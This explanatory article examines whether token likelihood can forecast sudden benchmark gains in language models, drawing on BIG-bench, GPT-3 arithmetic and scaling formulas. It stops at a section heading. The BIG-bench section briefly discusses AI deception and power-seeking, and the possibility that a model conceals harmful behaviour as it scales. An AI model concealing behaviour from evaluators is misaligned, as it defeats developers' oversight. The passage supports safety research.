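# Token likelihood as advance warning of sudden benchmark gains in language models

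## Token probabilities, benchmark scores and advance warning

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a single character. Developers train it on large collections of text and then measure its abilities on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. As developers build larger models, or train one model for longer, many benchmark scores rise steadily, but some stay near zero, or at the level of random guessing, and then rise sharply. Some researchers think the model acquires an ability abruptly in these cases. Others think the probability of the right answer rises smoothly throughout, but the rise doesn't show up until late under all-or-nothing scoring. If the probability does rise first, it might give advance warning of a jump, which would be useful when the ability is dangerous or expensive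 to reach.

### From token probabilities to scores

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These probabilities add up to 1. To produce an answer, a program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The program can always pick the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or draw one at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are (Havlík 2025, *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*).

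Pretraining loss is the average of −ln *p* over every token of a body of general text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It is measured in nats, and one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability. A loss of 2 nats means that the model typically gave the actual next token a probability of about 0.14. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce this loss. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss.

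Answer log-likelihood applies the same logarithm to a different text. A researcher feeds the model a benchmark question followed by the reference answer, reads off the probability of each answer token given everything before it, and adds the logarithms:

ln P(answer | question) = ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ

Researchers can measure token likelihood without having the model generate any text. Papers often average the negative log-likelihood over tokens and call the result the cross-entropy loss on the task, which is easy to confuse with pretraining loss.

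Exact match and pass rate depend on what the model writes. Exact match is 1 if the whole output equals the reference answer and 0 otherwise, so a sum with four of five digits right scores 0. The pass rate is the probability that one sampled output solves the task. Evaluators estimate it as the fraction of sampled outputs that succeed, so they can miss a low pass rate if they draw too few. If the true pass rate is one in a thousand, 100 draws will contain no success about nine times out of ten.

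Suppose only one five-token answer counts as correct, and the model gives each of its tokens the same probability, given the correct tokens before it. The chance of sampling the whole answer is then the per-token probability raised to the fifth power, so the two change at different rates.

| Probability per token | Answer log-likelihood (nats) | Chance of the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −8.0 | 0.03% |
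| 0.5 | −3.5 | 3% |
| 0.8 | −1.1 | 33% |
| 0.95 | −0.3 | 77% |

For a five-token answer, raising the probability of each correct token from 0.2 to 0.5 adds 4.6 nats of log-likelihood but only three percentage points to the pass rate. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.95 adds 3.2 nats and 74 points. The curve is steeper for longer answers. At 0.8 per token, a one-token answer is right 80% of the time and a twenty-token answer about 1% of the time.

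*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) builds on this arithmetic, combining it with a formula for how loss falls as models grow. A set of Stanford slides on the paper, published under the same title by the ReFORM Reading Group (2026), derives the product by assuming that tokens are independent. This assumption is stronger than necessary, because the chain rule of probability gives the same product when each factor is the probability given the correct tokens before it. The group also raises a more important doubt about whether many of the abilities people care about are smooth functions of per-token probabilities.

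Token likelihoods and scores are less closely related on real benchmarks, for several reasons. Under greedy decoding, the model outputs the correct token once its probability exceeds that of every other token, so a rise from 0.49 to 0.51 can change the output completely. Many tasks also accept more than one output. A programming problem has many correct solutions, and the pass rate is the sum of their probabilities, so it can be high while the one reference solution remains very improbable. Averaging log-likelihoods can also hide correct answers. If a test has two questions with answer log-likelihoods of 0 and −10, the average is −5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.7%, yet the expected score is 50%. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that on multiple-choice tests, the likelihood of the right option alone does not show whether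 the model can tell it from the wrong ones.

Pretraining loss is even less closely tied to any one benchmark score, because it averages over all kinds of text and the tokens relevant to a given task may be a tiny share of the total. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes an experiment in which Elhady and colleagues continued training Llama 2 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on text in Basque, Arabic or Indonesian. One version trained only on the new language, and the other trained on a mix that included 20% English. The two reached almost identical perplexity on held-out text in the new language, so perplexity alone would not have predicted the gap of up to seven points between them on multiple-choice benchmarks. In Basque, the version with English jumped eight points between training steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the other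 never rose sharply.

### What counts as an emergent ability

These jumps are called emergent abilities, a term from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and added that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. On a plot of score against scale, performance stays near random up to some threshold scale and then rises well above random. They measured scale mostly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, and sometimes by the number of parameters. The two usually grow together, but Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters and took a similar amount of compute to train.

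Three-digit addition is a standard example of a sudden gain. According to Berti and colleagues, a model with 6 billion parameters gets 1% of such sums right, one with 13 billion gets 8%, and one with 175 billion gets 80%. These sizes belong to OpenAI's GPT-3 family, which has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters. Training compute increases more than 13-fold between those two sizes, so the gain looks sudden partly because there are no intermediate models.

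Schaeffer and colleagues split the claim into sharpness and unpredictability, and either can occur without the other. In the five-token example, if the per-token probability rose by a steady amount with each doubling of compute, the exact-match score would rise sharply from near zero, but anyone tracking the probability could predict roughly when. A score could also rise gradually, starting at a point nobody had predicted.

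One failed forecast concerned the Word in Context benchmark, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be at fault and proposed trying a different kind of model. According to Wei and colleagues, Google's PaLM later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters without the proposed architectural changes.

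A jump in benchmark score is not necessarily predictable, even when an underlying quantity changes smoothly. Wei and colleagues computed the loss on the reference answers for six tasks on which the scores of LaMDA, a family of Google models, had jumped. On all six, the loss improved as the small models grew, even while their scores stayed at the floor. But on the three tasks where the model had to write out an answer, the loss curve bent at the same model size at which the score rose sharply. Wei and colleagues concluded that the analysis gave no straightforward way to predict such jumps.

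The scale at which an ability appears also differs between model families. On 14 tasks, PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not, perhaps because PaLM had better training data. A forecast that an ability will appear at a given amount of compute therefore holds, at best, for one family of models trained in one way.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points to studies that call an ability emergent simply because nobody trained the model for it, whether or not it appeared suddenly. But the 2022 definition remains the common one, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents it, alongside the objection that smoother metrics remove the jump.

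### Two axes

A benchmark gain can be sudden across models of increasing size or within one training run, and researchers do not always specify which they mean. Across sizes, each data point is a separately trained model. The points are few and far apart in compute, and a forecaster has to extrapolate from finished small models to a large one that may not exist yet. Within one run, the points are checkpoints, which are copies of the same model saved during training. A laboratory can save as many as it likes, and any warning comes while there is still time to stop the run.

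A sudden gain across model sizes does not imply a sudden gain during training, or vice versa. If every model in a family learns to add gradually, but only the largest trains long enough to finish learning, the ability appears suddenly when plotted by model size but gradually when plotted by checkpoint. The reverse happens when each run acquires the ability within a few hundred steps, but final scores rise in small increments across closely spaced model sizes because they depend on how many of the component skills each model has learned by the end of training.

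Warning time is measured as a ratio of compute across model sizes (for example, "the signal appeared at a tenth of the compute") and as a number of training steps within a single run.

### Lead, and three tests for a warning

Lead is the gap between the moment a rule fixed in advance raises a forecast and the moment the task score crosses a set mark. Within a run,

lead = *t*(event) − *t*(alarm)

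so a positive value means that the alarm came first. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, an unreviewed preprint by a single author, adds the bookkeeping that the definition needs. An alarm after the event earns no lead, a run in which the ability appears without any alarm counts as a miss, and an alarm in a run where the ability never appears counts as a false alarm.

A signal that tracks an event closely can still give no advance warning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a monitor for models that start to behave harmfully during further training. The event occurs when the observed rate of harmful behaviour crosses 6%, and the alarm occurs when a predictor's estimate of that rate crosses 6%. Four alarms came before the event, 16 came at the same time and four came after it, for an average lead of 0.4 steps.

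Whether a smooth quantity such as answer log-likelihood would have given advance warning depends partly on whether it moved before the benchmark score did, whether someone could have set the warning threshold without knowing the outcome, and how often it moves when no new ability follows.

The likelihood of the correct answer nearly always rises before the benchmark score does, for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. Suppose the answer to a sum has five digits, each a token, and the vocabulary holds 50,000 tokens. An untrained model spreads its probability about evenly, so the answer's log-likelihood is near −54 nats. A model that has learned only that answers to sums consist of digits gives each correct digit a probability of one in ten, for a total of −11.5 nats. It has gained more than 42 nats but still cannot add. Its pass rate is one in 100,000, and reaching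 50% would take about another 11 nats. A likelihood curve plotted afterwards will therefore show a long, smooth rise before the jump in score, whether or not anyone could have used that rise as a warning.

How early a warning comes matters, as well as whether it comes before the gain. Howe trained 30 small models that differed only in their random seed and compared two alarms for the ability to copy repeated sequences. One alarm was based on training loss and the other on a precursor, an internal change that comes before the ability. The two alarms were equally good at predicting the order in which the models would gain the ability, but the loss alarm fired a median of 50 steps ahead and the precursor alarm a median of 975 steps ahead.

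A warning based on token probabilities needs a threshold, and it is easy to choose one that nobody could have known during training. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) uses the first point at which the average log-probability of the correct answer passes the midpoint between its initial and final values and stays there for three checkpoints. This point comes 3 to 15 times earlier than the one defined by accuracy, but it can be identified only after training ends because it depends on the final value. Accuracy at the midpoint is typically between 0 and 15%. The definition of the event being predicted can have the same flaw. Howe first defined the event as half of each run's own maximum, then switched to an absolute mark after a late outlier in one run broke the definition.

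In the simplest case, the log-likelihood needed for a given score can be known in advance. If only one string counts as correct and the program samples from the model, a 50% pass rate corresponds to an answer log-likelihood of −0.7 nats, whatever the task or answer length. The forecaster still has to predict when the model will reach that level by extrapolating the likelihood curve, including any bends, from the points available at the time. Ecologists face the same difficulty with early signs of population collapse. *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* contrasts simulations, where researchers assess a signal after the fact, with the position of a manager who does not know whether the birds are about to crash.

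A model that never learns to add would still gain the 42 nats that come from learning to answer in digits, so this gain can be a false alarm. Counting false alarms requires tasks or runs in which the ability never appeared, and much of the evidence leaves these out. Wei and colleagues analyzed the loss on six tasks, all chosen because performance on them had jumped. Their paper also lists dozens of tasks on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models stayed at chance, but it does not report the loss on those. The loss may well have improved there too, since *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* cites earlier work in which the perplexity of correct options improved smoothly on almost all tasks in BIG-Bench, the collection from which these tasks come. An improvement that occurs on nearly every task cannot show which ones are about to jump.

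Howe tested for false alarms by training models in which the ability could not form. In one artificial language, designed so that the precursor was useful in itself, the precursor alarm went off in 10 out of 10 such runs. Fields with a longer record of early-warning research have also found false alarms. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, a study of financial markets, found that every known crash followed a period of rising variability, but that seven other strong rises were not followed by a crash. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show the standard warning signals and never undergo a transition.

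## BIG-bench: seven tasks that jumped in 2022

One of the earliest disputes over likelihood as a warning concerned BIG-bench, the collection from which Wei and colleagues took the tasks described above. Hundreds of researchers contributed more than 200 tasks, from arithmetic and logic puzzles to guessing a film from a row of emoji. Some tasks are multiple-choice, and others require a written answer. Srivastava and colleagues, who introduced the benchmark, ran the tasks on models of increasing size and found seven on which the score rose sharply at some model size.

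Scores that are already rising can be extrapolated fairly well. In Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance*, an S-shaped curve fitted to weaker models' scores predicted the scores of models with ten times the compute with an average error of 6 percentage points. But a curve can't be usefully fitted when every small model scores near zero, and Epoch AI found that this made sharp gains on individual tasks hard to predict. Answer log-likelihood looked like a way around the problem because it can change while the score is still near zero.

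### How the benchmark measures a jump

Srivastava and colleagues put numbers on the shape of a scaling curve with two measures, linearity and breakthroughness. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, use the same formulas. Let *y*₁, *y*₂, …, *y*ₙ be the scores of *n* models on one task, ordered from the smallest model to the largest. Both measures start from the overall improvement:

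I(*y*) = sign(position of highest score − position of lowest score) × (highest score − lowest score)

The sign is negative if the best score belongs to a smaller model than the worst score does, so a task on which models get worse with size has a negative value. Each measure then divides the improvement by a typical step between neighbouring models:

linearity = I(*y*) / √ mean of (*y*ᵢ₊₁ − *y*ᵢ)²

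breakthroughness = I(*y*) / √ median of (*y*ᵢ₊₁ − *y*ᵢ)²

Linearity and breakthroughness differ only in that the first uses a mean and the second a median. One huge step raises the mean and so lowers linearity. The size of that step doesn't affect the median, so breakthroughness is high when most steps are tiny and one or two account for nearly all of the gain. Three invented tasks, each with six models, show the effect.

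| Scores, smallest to largest model (%) | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 50 | 2.4 | 50 |
| 2, 0, 3, 1, 2, 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Neither measure can forecast a breakthrough. Without the largest model, the top two rows of the table both have a value of 4.0 on each measure, because multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change either measure. The label "breakthrough" therefore depends on the largest model's result, which is what a forecaster would want to know in advance. The formulas also use only the order of the models, not their sizes, so they don't account for wide gaps in size like the one in the GPT-3 family.

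A task's label may depend on the random seed used in training. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to count, using the same data and settings but different random seeds, and computed both measures for each seed's scaling curve. Some seeds gave a sharp breakthrough and others a nearly straight line. BIG-bench plots, like most scaling plots, show one trained model at each size, so they can't show this variation.

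### The same tasks in log-likelihood

Srivastava and colleagues then plotted the seven tasks with the log-likelihood of the reference answer per character in place of the score. The log-likelihood rose steadily with model size, even at sizes where the score was still flat. Zhao and colleagues cite the BIG-bench paper for the general finding that continuous metrics turn apparent emergence into smooth curves, a point that Schaeffer and colleagues later argued using GPT-3's arithmetic results.

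Dividing by characters allows comparison between models that split text into tokens differently. But it also removes the length of the answer, which a forecaster needs to calculate a score. If an answer has *m* characters and a log-likelihood of ℓ per character, the model produces exactly that answer with probability *e*<sup>*m*ℓ</sup>. At −0.1 nats per character, a five-character answer has a probability of 61%, a 20-character answer 14% and a 50-character answer 0.7%. Two tasks can therefore have the same curve on the second plot while the model solves one most of the time and almost never solves the other.

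### Whether, but not when

In 2022 some AI safety researchers found the pair of plots cautiously encouraging. They were worried about abilities such as deception, power-seeking (acquiring resources or influence beyond what a task needs) and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as being an AI system). If one of these appeared abruptly as models were scaled up, developers would have no milder version to learn from and no chance to practise countermeasures. The researchers argued that BIG-bench suggested such abilities might develop more gradually, because the likelihood of right answers had been rising on tasks the models could not yet do.

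On this view, a developer could write examples of an unwanted behaviour and track whether the probability that successive models assign to them rises. The developer might even test countermeasures while the behaviour was still too improbable to appear in ordinary samples.

The proponents soon narrowed their claim, saying that the trend could indicate whether a behaviour would eventually appear, but not at what scale. A rising log-likelihood would be a reason to worry about training larger models, and it could help researchers choose which of many hypothetical failures to work on, but it would not identify a size at which to stop.

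Choosing which text to score is also harder for a behaviour than for an arithmetic problem. Language models can already write dialogue for a con artist, so a high probability for deceptive text may show only that the model can play a character. The proponents suggested measuring behaviour under normal use, for example by asking a model trained as an assistant direct questions about what it wants, without prompting it to misbehave. They also considered it suspicious if the likelihood of a harmful behaviour rose steadily and then fell at some scale, because the model might have started to conceal the behaviour.

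### Objections to the inference

Critics asked what likelihood value should signal a jump. The smooth likelihood curves did not visibly change at the model sizes where the scores turned upward, and nobody had proposed a threshold that could be set in advance. To a critic, the two plots side by side illustrated the opposite claim equally well, that a smooth likelihood curve does not show where the scores will jump.

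A more serious problem was that the plot, like Wei and colleagues' analysis of loss, left out the tasks whose scores stayed flat. If likelihood also rose smoothly on those tasks, nobody could have picked out the seven that jumped from the likelihood curves alone. A critic compared this to the Wason selection task, a psychology experiment in which people asked to test a rule tend to check cases that could confirm it and neglect those that could refute it. At worst, rising likelihood would be necessary for a jump but not sufficient, since a model can improve at many tasks without its scores jumping.

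*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) comes close to supplying the missing comparison. It selects 6 BIG-bench tasks that showed breakthroughs and 12 that improved gradually, and tracks how the perplexity of the correct and incorrect options changes with perplexity on held-out general text. Accuracy on the breakthrough tasks rose steeply once general perplexity fell below 8 (a loss of about 2.1 nats per token). At that point, the perplexity gap between correct and incorrect options began to widen in the models with 30 billion and 175 billion parameters.

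This gives the kind of number the critics had asked for, but it was taken afterwards from six tasks already known to jump. The gap widened at the same time as accuracy rose, so it gave little or no advance warning. The comparison tasks all improved gradually, and none stayed flat.

Tasks that never improve are hard to identify, because a flat score may result from the prompt. In the BIG-bench task Web of Lies, the model must work out whether someone is telling the truth. Under the standard prompt, accuracy stayed at about 50%, the level of chance, at every model size. With a prompt that led the model to write out its reasoning first, accuracy rose from about 45% in the smallest models to nearly 100% in the largest. A test of likelihood curves that classed Web of Lies as flat would have counted a correct warning as a false alarm.

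Another objection is that a behaviour can become more likely merely because the model's writing has become more coherent. Small models often produce garbled text, and any well-formed passage, harmful or harmless, has a low probability under them. The log-likelihood of a coherent example of some behaviour splits into two parts:

ln P(coherent and harmful) = ln P(coherent) + ln P(harmful | coherent)

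Suppose a small model writes coherently 1% of the time and a large one 50% of the time, and one in a thousand coherent passages from each is harmful. The log-likelihood of coherent harmful text is 3.9 nats higher in the large model, a 50-fold increase in likelihood, even though its coherent text is no more likely to be harmful. The relevant quantity is the second term, the likelihood of harm given coherence, and measuring it requires a comparison with coherent text that does not show the behaviour. Wei and colleagues' multiple-choice data pose a similar problem, because the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers rose together for a while before separating.

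Log-likelihood could also fail to give warning, because it might stay extremely low until shortly before an ability appears. Critics pointed out that the estimated probability of a chimpanzee coming up with algebra would be near zero, although humans, who are close relatives, did so. A flat likelihood curve may also mean only that the test examples are phrased in a way that no model would use. The absence of a rise is therefore only weak evidence against a future ability.

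Proponents and opponents also disagreed about what a smooth curve implies for the inside of the model. Proponents argued that if log-likelihood and accuracy improve on the same questions, the natural guess is that one gradual change underlies both and the abruptness comes from the scoring. Opponents replied that a smooth average is compatible with abrupt internal changes. For example, the mechanism that lets a model copy repeated sequences forms quickly during training but leaves only a small bump in the overall loss. Proponents accepted the example but noted that it affects a narrow slice of text, where accuracy and likelihood do improve together, whereas on BIG-bench both quantities came from the same questions. This argument supports a common cause on the seven tasks, but both sides acknowledged that it is less help to a forecaster who does not yet know which slice of text to examine.

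### Locating the jump, and a blinded test

The likelihood curve alone is not enough to predict where the jump comes, because that also depends on how the task defines success, how long the answers are, and how much the model's probabilities vary between questions. A task that requires several correct steps in a row behaves like the five-token answers described earlier.

Accuracy also depends on how much the questions vary. On a task with one-token answers and greedy decoding, the margin on a question is the log-probability of the correct token minus that of its strongest rival, and the model answers correctly when the margin is positive. If the margins are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, accuracy is 16% when the average margin is −σ, 50% when it is zero and 84% when it is +σ.

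If the average margin grows by one nat with each doubling of compute and σ is half a nat, accuracy goes from 16% to 84% within a single doubling. If σ is four nats, the same gain takes eight doublings. The average margin grows at the same rate in both cases, so only the spread determines whether the gain looks like a jump. An evaluator can measure both the average and the spread on small models, so in this simple case they can predict at what level of compute the jump will occur, provided the trend holds.

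Proponents suggested a test of whether real tasks are like this. A forecaster would receive the definition of success on a task, the smaller models' answer log-likelihoods, and how much those models' probabilities vary within and between questions, but not the larger models' scores. The forecaster would then write down the model size at which the score should rise sharply and compare it with the outcome. The same procedure would produce a genuine prediction if the larger model did not exist yet. One defender expected the test to succeed but did not quantify that expectation, and offered to make the disagreement precise enough to bet on.

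Both sides agreed that until someone ran a blinded test, the plots were evidence only that prediction might be possible. Researchers have since used smaller models to forecast larger models' scores on code and maths problems, but that is different from sorting BIG-bench tasks into those that will jump and those that will not. A fair blinded test would have to include tasks that stayed flat under the same prompts, and record forecasts of "no jump" as well as forecasts of where a jump occurs. Otherwise a forecaster who predicted a jump everywhere would look well calibrated on the seven tasks. The test would also need tasks whose results the forecaster had not seen, which rules out most of BIG-bench for anyone who has read the 2022 plots.

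### Bends beyond the last data point

Even a good blinded forecast assumes that the curve continues as it began. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), by Caballero and colleagues, addresses this assumption with a formula for scaling curves made of straight stretches, on logarithmic axes, joined by smooth bends. With a single bend, the formula for a loss or error *y* at scale *x* is

*y* = *a* + *b x*^(−*c*₀) · (1 + (*x*/*d*)^(1/*f*))^(−*c*₁*f*)

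Here *a* is the level the curve approaches at very large scale, *b* sets its height, and *d* is the scale at which it bends. Well below *d*, the last factor is close to 1 and the curve falls with slope *c*₀, while well above *d* it falls with slope *c*₀ + *c*₁. Smaller values of *f* make the bend sharper.

The value of *f* limits forecasting. If a forecaster's largest model is at a tenth of the scale *d* and *c*₁ is 1, then with *f* = 1 the last factor has already lowered the part of the curve above *a* by about 9%, which careful measurements might detect. With *f* = 0.25, it has lowered that part by 0.0025%, far below the noise in any benchmark. No method of fitting can recover a sharp bend beyond the available points, because it leaves almost no trace in them, but a gradual bend can be extrapolated from points close enough to it.

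Likelihood has this limit as much as any score does. Using it removes the sharpness that comes from all-or-nothing scoring, but the likelihood itself can still bend sharply. On Wei and colleagues' three written-answer tasks, the loss bent as the score rose, so a forecaster who extended the shallow stretch before the bend would have expected the gain to come at a much larger scale than it did.

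## GPT-3 arithmetic under a smoother metric

In the BIG-bench plots, scores jumped while likelihood rose steadily, but the plots did not show why. In April 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues offered an explanation, with a formula and three sets of experiments, the first on GPT-3's arithmetic. The paper won an outstanding paper award that year at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference.

Schaeffer et al. (2023) argued that many reported emergent abilities come from the researcher's choice of metric. Scoring the same model family's outputs on a task with a different metric can make a jump appear or disappear. They also named two lesser causes: tests with too few questions to detect a weak model's rare successes, and evaluations of too few large models.

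### From a falling loss to a sudden score

Suppose the models in a family differ only in their number of parameters, *N*, and the average loss per answer token falls as a power law:

loss per token = (*N*/*c*)^(−*a*)

Here *c* is the size at which the loss is 1 nat, and *a* sets how fast it falls. With *a* = 0.3, a model ten times larger has half the loss. The probability of the correct token is then

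*p* = exp(−(*N*/*c*)^(−*a*))

where exp(*x*) means *e* raised to the power *x*. As with the five-token answers earlier, the chance of an exact match on *L* tokens is the *L*th power of this:

exact match = *p*^*L* = exp(−*L* (*N*/*c*)^(−*a*))

Schaeffer and colleagues used the power law only as an illustration. But the ReFORM Reading Group noted that their argument depends on some underlying scaling law, and the best-known laws describe loss on general text, which may not fall at the same rate as loss on the answers to one type of arithmetic problem.

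The smoother metric is token edit distance, the smallest number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to turn the model's output into the reference answer. If the output has the right length, this is roughly the number of wrong tokens. Its expected value is then *L*(1 − *p*), which is proportional to the error rate per token, whereas exact match depends on the *L*th power of *p*.

For a five-token answer with *a* = 1, the expected number of wrong tokens falls from 5.0 to 3.2 as the model grows from a tenth of *c* to *c*, while exact match stays below 1%. From *c* to 10*c*, exact match rises from 0.7% to 61% and the expected number of wrong tokens falls from 3.2 to 0.5. Edit distance therefore improves before exact match does, but it also improves quickly during the jump. With *a* = 0.3, the same growth from *c* to 10*c* raises exact match only from 0.7% to 8%, so all-or-nothing scoring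 produces a sharp jump only when the loss is also falling fast.

On the usual plot, with model size on a logarithmic axis, the formula implies that a longer answer moves the whole curve towards larger models without changing its shape. Making the answer five times longer has the same effect as dividing the model's size by 5^(1/*a*), which is 5 when *a* = 1 and about 210 when *a* = 0.3. This differs slightly from the common claim that longer answers make the jump sharper. Miranda, a co-author of the paper, told the website AIhub in 2024 that jumps should occur even for one-token answers and be worse for longer ones. A short answer can look as though it has no jump only because even the smallest models tested are already past the flat part of its curve. The GPT-3 results fit this pattern, since Wei and colleagues put the emergence of three-digit addition and subtraction at 13 billion parameters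 and of the four- and five-digit versions at 175 billion.

### Scoring the same sums twice

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the four GPT-3 models available through OpenAI's API in March 2023, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. The researchers collected answers at temperatures of 0 and 1 and scored the same answers by exact match and by token edit distance.

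Exact-match accuracy on four- and five-digit answers stayed near zero for the smaller models and rose sharply at the largest, while performance measured by token edit distance improved steadily with model size. For a model of any size, the number of errors grew roughly in proportion to answer length, as the formula implies.

They then kept exact match but generated many more questions. Every model, including the smallest, now scored above chance on both tasks, so the earlier scores of zero had come partly from small tests. Accuracy fell by a roughly constant factor with each extra digit.

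More questions can therefore reveal progress without any change of metric, but the number needed rises quickly as accuracy falls. A model that is right once in 10,000 attempts needs about 100,000 questions to produce ten successes. A program can generate endless sums, but people write most benchmarks by hand, and logical arguments, a BIG-bench task on which scores jumped, has only 32 questions. Measuring the log-likelihood of the answer avoids the need for so many questions.

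However, the GPT-3 experiment did not measure answer log-likelihood. Edit distance depends on the tokens the model writes, so under greedy decoding it does not change if the probability of a correct digit rises from 1% to 20% while another digit remains more probable. Edit distance can therefore miss early progress for the same reason exact match does, though to a lesser degree.

The evidence for smoothness is also limited, because the experiment tested only four models, with a 26-fold gap between the largest two, at 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. A line joining those two points would look smooth even if performance jumped somewhere between them. The experiment shows that partial credit makes the small models' progress visible, but it cannot show that errors fell at a steady rate across the gap.

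### Two metrics and 92% of the jumps

Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely on published results for other model families. They reasoned that if jumps result from the scoring, jumps should cluster under particular metrics across many tasks. They applied the breakthroughness formula, which they called the emergence score, to results under BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics, and at most five showed any possible jumps.

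A high score on this formula only suggests a jump, so they also used Wei's hand-compiled list, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, which draws on many papers and includes 67 BIG-bench tasks. The BIG-bench jumps on the list appeared under only four of the 39 metrics. More than 92% appeared under either exact match or multiple choice grade, which is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise.

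The 92% figure needs a baseline that the paper does not give. If those two metrics also scored about 92% of the tasks that did not jump, their share of the jumps would be unremarkable. Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks, classing 67 as emergent, 58 as smoothly improving and 45 as flat, and put the other 40 in none of these groups. The smoothly improving tasks include a multiple-choice version of simple arithmetic, so a task can improve gradually even with all-or-nothing scoring.

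Schaeffer and colleagues next took multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA's grade had jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. For a question with two possible outcomes, the Brier score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability that the model gave to the correct one, so a probability of 0.4 scores 0.36 and a probability of 0.6 scores 0.16. This result is more direct evidence about likelihood than the GPT-3 experiment, because the Brier score uses the model's probabilities instead of its written answers.

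They also warned that some claimed jumps might be chance findings, since BIG-bench has so many combinations of task, metric and model family to search. They estimated about a million combinations, although the figures they listed (220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families) multiply to 88,000. With either total, a few curves with one odd step are likely to turn up by chance.

### Jumps made on purpose

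The third set of experiments tested the argument in reverse. Miranda described them as interventions, in which the researchers changed only the metric and saw a jump that had not been there before. They chose image tasks because, as far as they knew, nobody had reported abrupt gains in vision models.

In one experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues used autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a small set of numbers and then try to rebuild it. As they enlarged the compressed layer, the average error on a collection of small photographs fell smoothly. When they instead measured the share of images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, that share stayed near zero and then rose sharply for some cutoffs.

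The other two experiments counted a group of images as correct only if the model classified every image in it correctly. One trained transformers of different sizes, the type of network behind most language models, to classify handwritten characters. The other trained older image networks of different sizes to classify handwritten digits. Accuracy on single images rose gradually with size, but the share of correct groups appeared to jump, as exact match does on an answer of several tokens.

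These experiments show that scoring alone can create a jump, because the researchers could see the underlying smooth curve, but they don't show that scoring created any particular jump in a language model. Grouping digits is also a simpler case than arithmetic, because the digit images are separate test items, whereas the digits of a sum depend on each other through carrying.

### How much notice the formula gives

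The formula can be used to calculate how much warning a forecast would give. Suppose a forecaster raises an alarm when the loss on ten-token answers implies an exact match of 1%, and the event being forecast is an exact match of 50%. The loss is 0.46 nats per token at 1% and 0.069 at 50%, which is 6.64 times lower. Under the power law, the model must therefore grow by a factor of 6.64^(1/*a*) between the alarm and the event. The answer length cancels out, so a three-token answer would give the same factor.

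| *a* | Growth from 1% to 10% | Growth from 1% to 50% | Growth from 1% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16× | 1,900× | 3.7 million× |
| 0.3 | 10× | 550× | 290,000× |
| 0.35 | 7× | 220× | 49,000× |
| 1 | 2× | 6.6× | 44× |
| 10 | 1.07× | 1.2× | 1.5× |

The forecast is sensitive to the exponent *a*. If *a* is 0.25 instead of 0.3, a model must be about 3.5 times larger to reach 50%. If the largest model in the family doubled in size every year, it would reach 50% after about eleven years instead of nine.

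An error of that size is easy to make. Suppose the forecaster has one model with a loss of 0.92 nats per token and another, ten times larger, with a loss of 0.46, which gives *a* = 0.3. If the smaller model's loss were really 0.82, an 11% difference, *a* would be 0.25. Exact match would hardly help detect the error, since the smaller model would score below 0.03% either way.

Under this formula, the warning is long when *a* is small because the score rises gradually. A larger *a* makes the jump more sudden and the warning shorter. The ReFORM Reading Group illustrated an almost vertical jump with *a* = 10, at which making a model 20% larger raises its exact match from 1% to 50%. Even if a forecaster raised the alarm at an exact match of one in a billion, a model only 1.4 times as large would reach 50%.

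GPT-3's results on three-digit addition fall in between. The models with 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters got 1%, 8% and 80% of the sums right. Fitting the formula to the first two scores gives *a* ≈ 0.9, and the fitted curve gives 79% at 175 billion parameters, very close to the actual 80%. The curve crosses 50% at about 54 billion parameters, roughly four times the size of the 13-billion model.

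That retrodiction is encouraging but weak. The published scores are rounded, which widens the estimate at 175 billion parameters to between 68% and 88%, and the 50% mark to between 39 billion and 79 billion parameters. GPT-3 has no model in that range, so nobody can check the crossing point. This is also one of the best-known jumps, and researchers proposed the formula after seeing it. The fit also needs two scores above zero, so a forecaster who had only the models below 6.7 billion parameters would have needed those models' answer log-likelihoods.

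### When the loss stops falling

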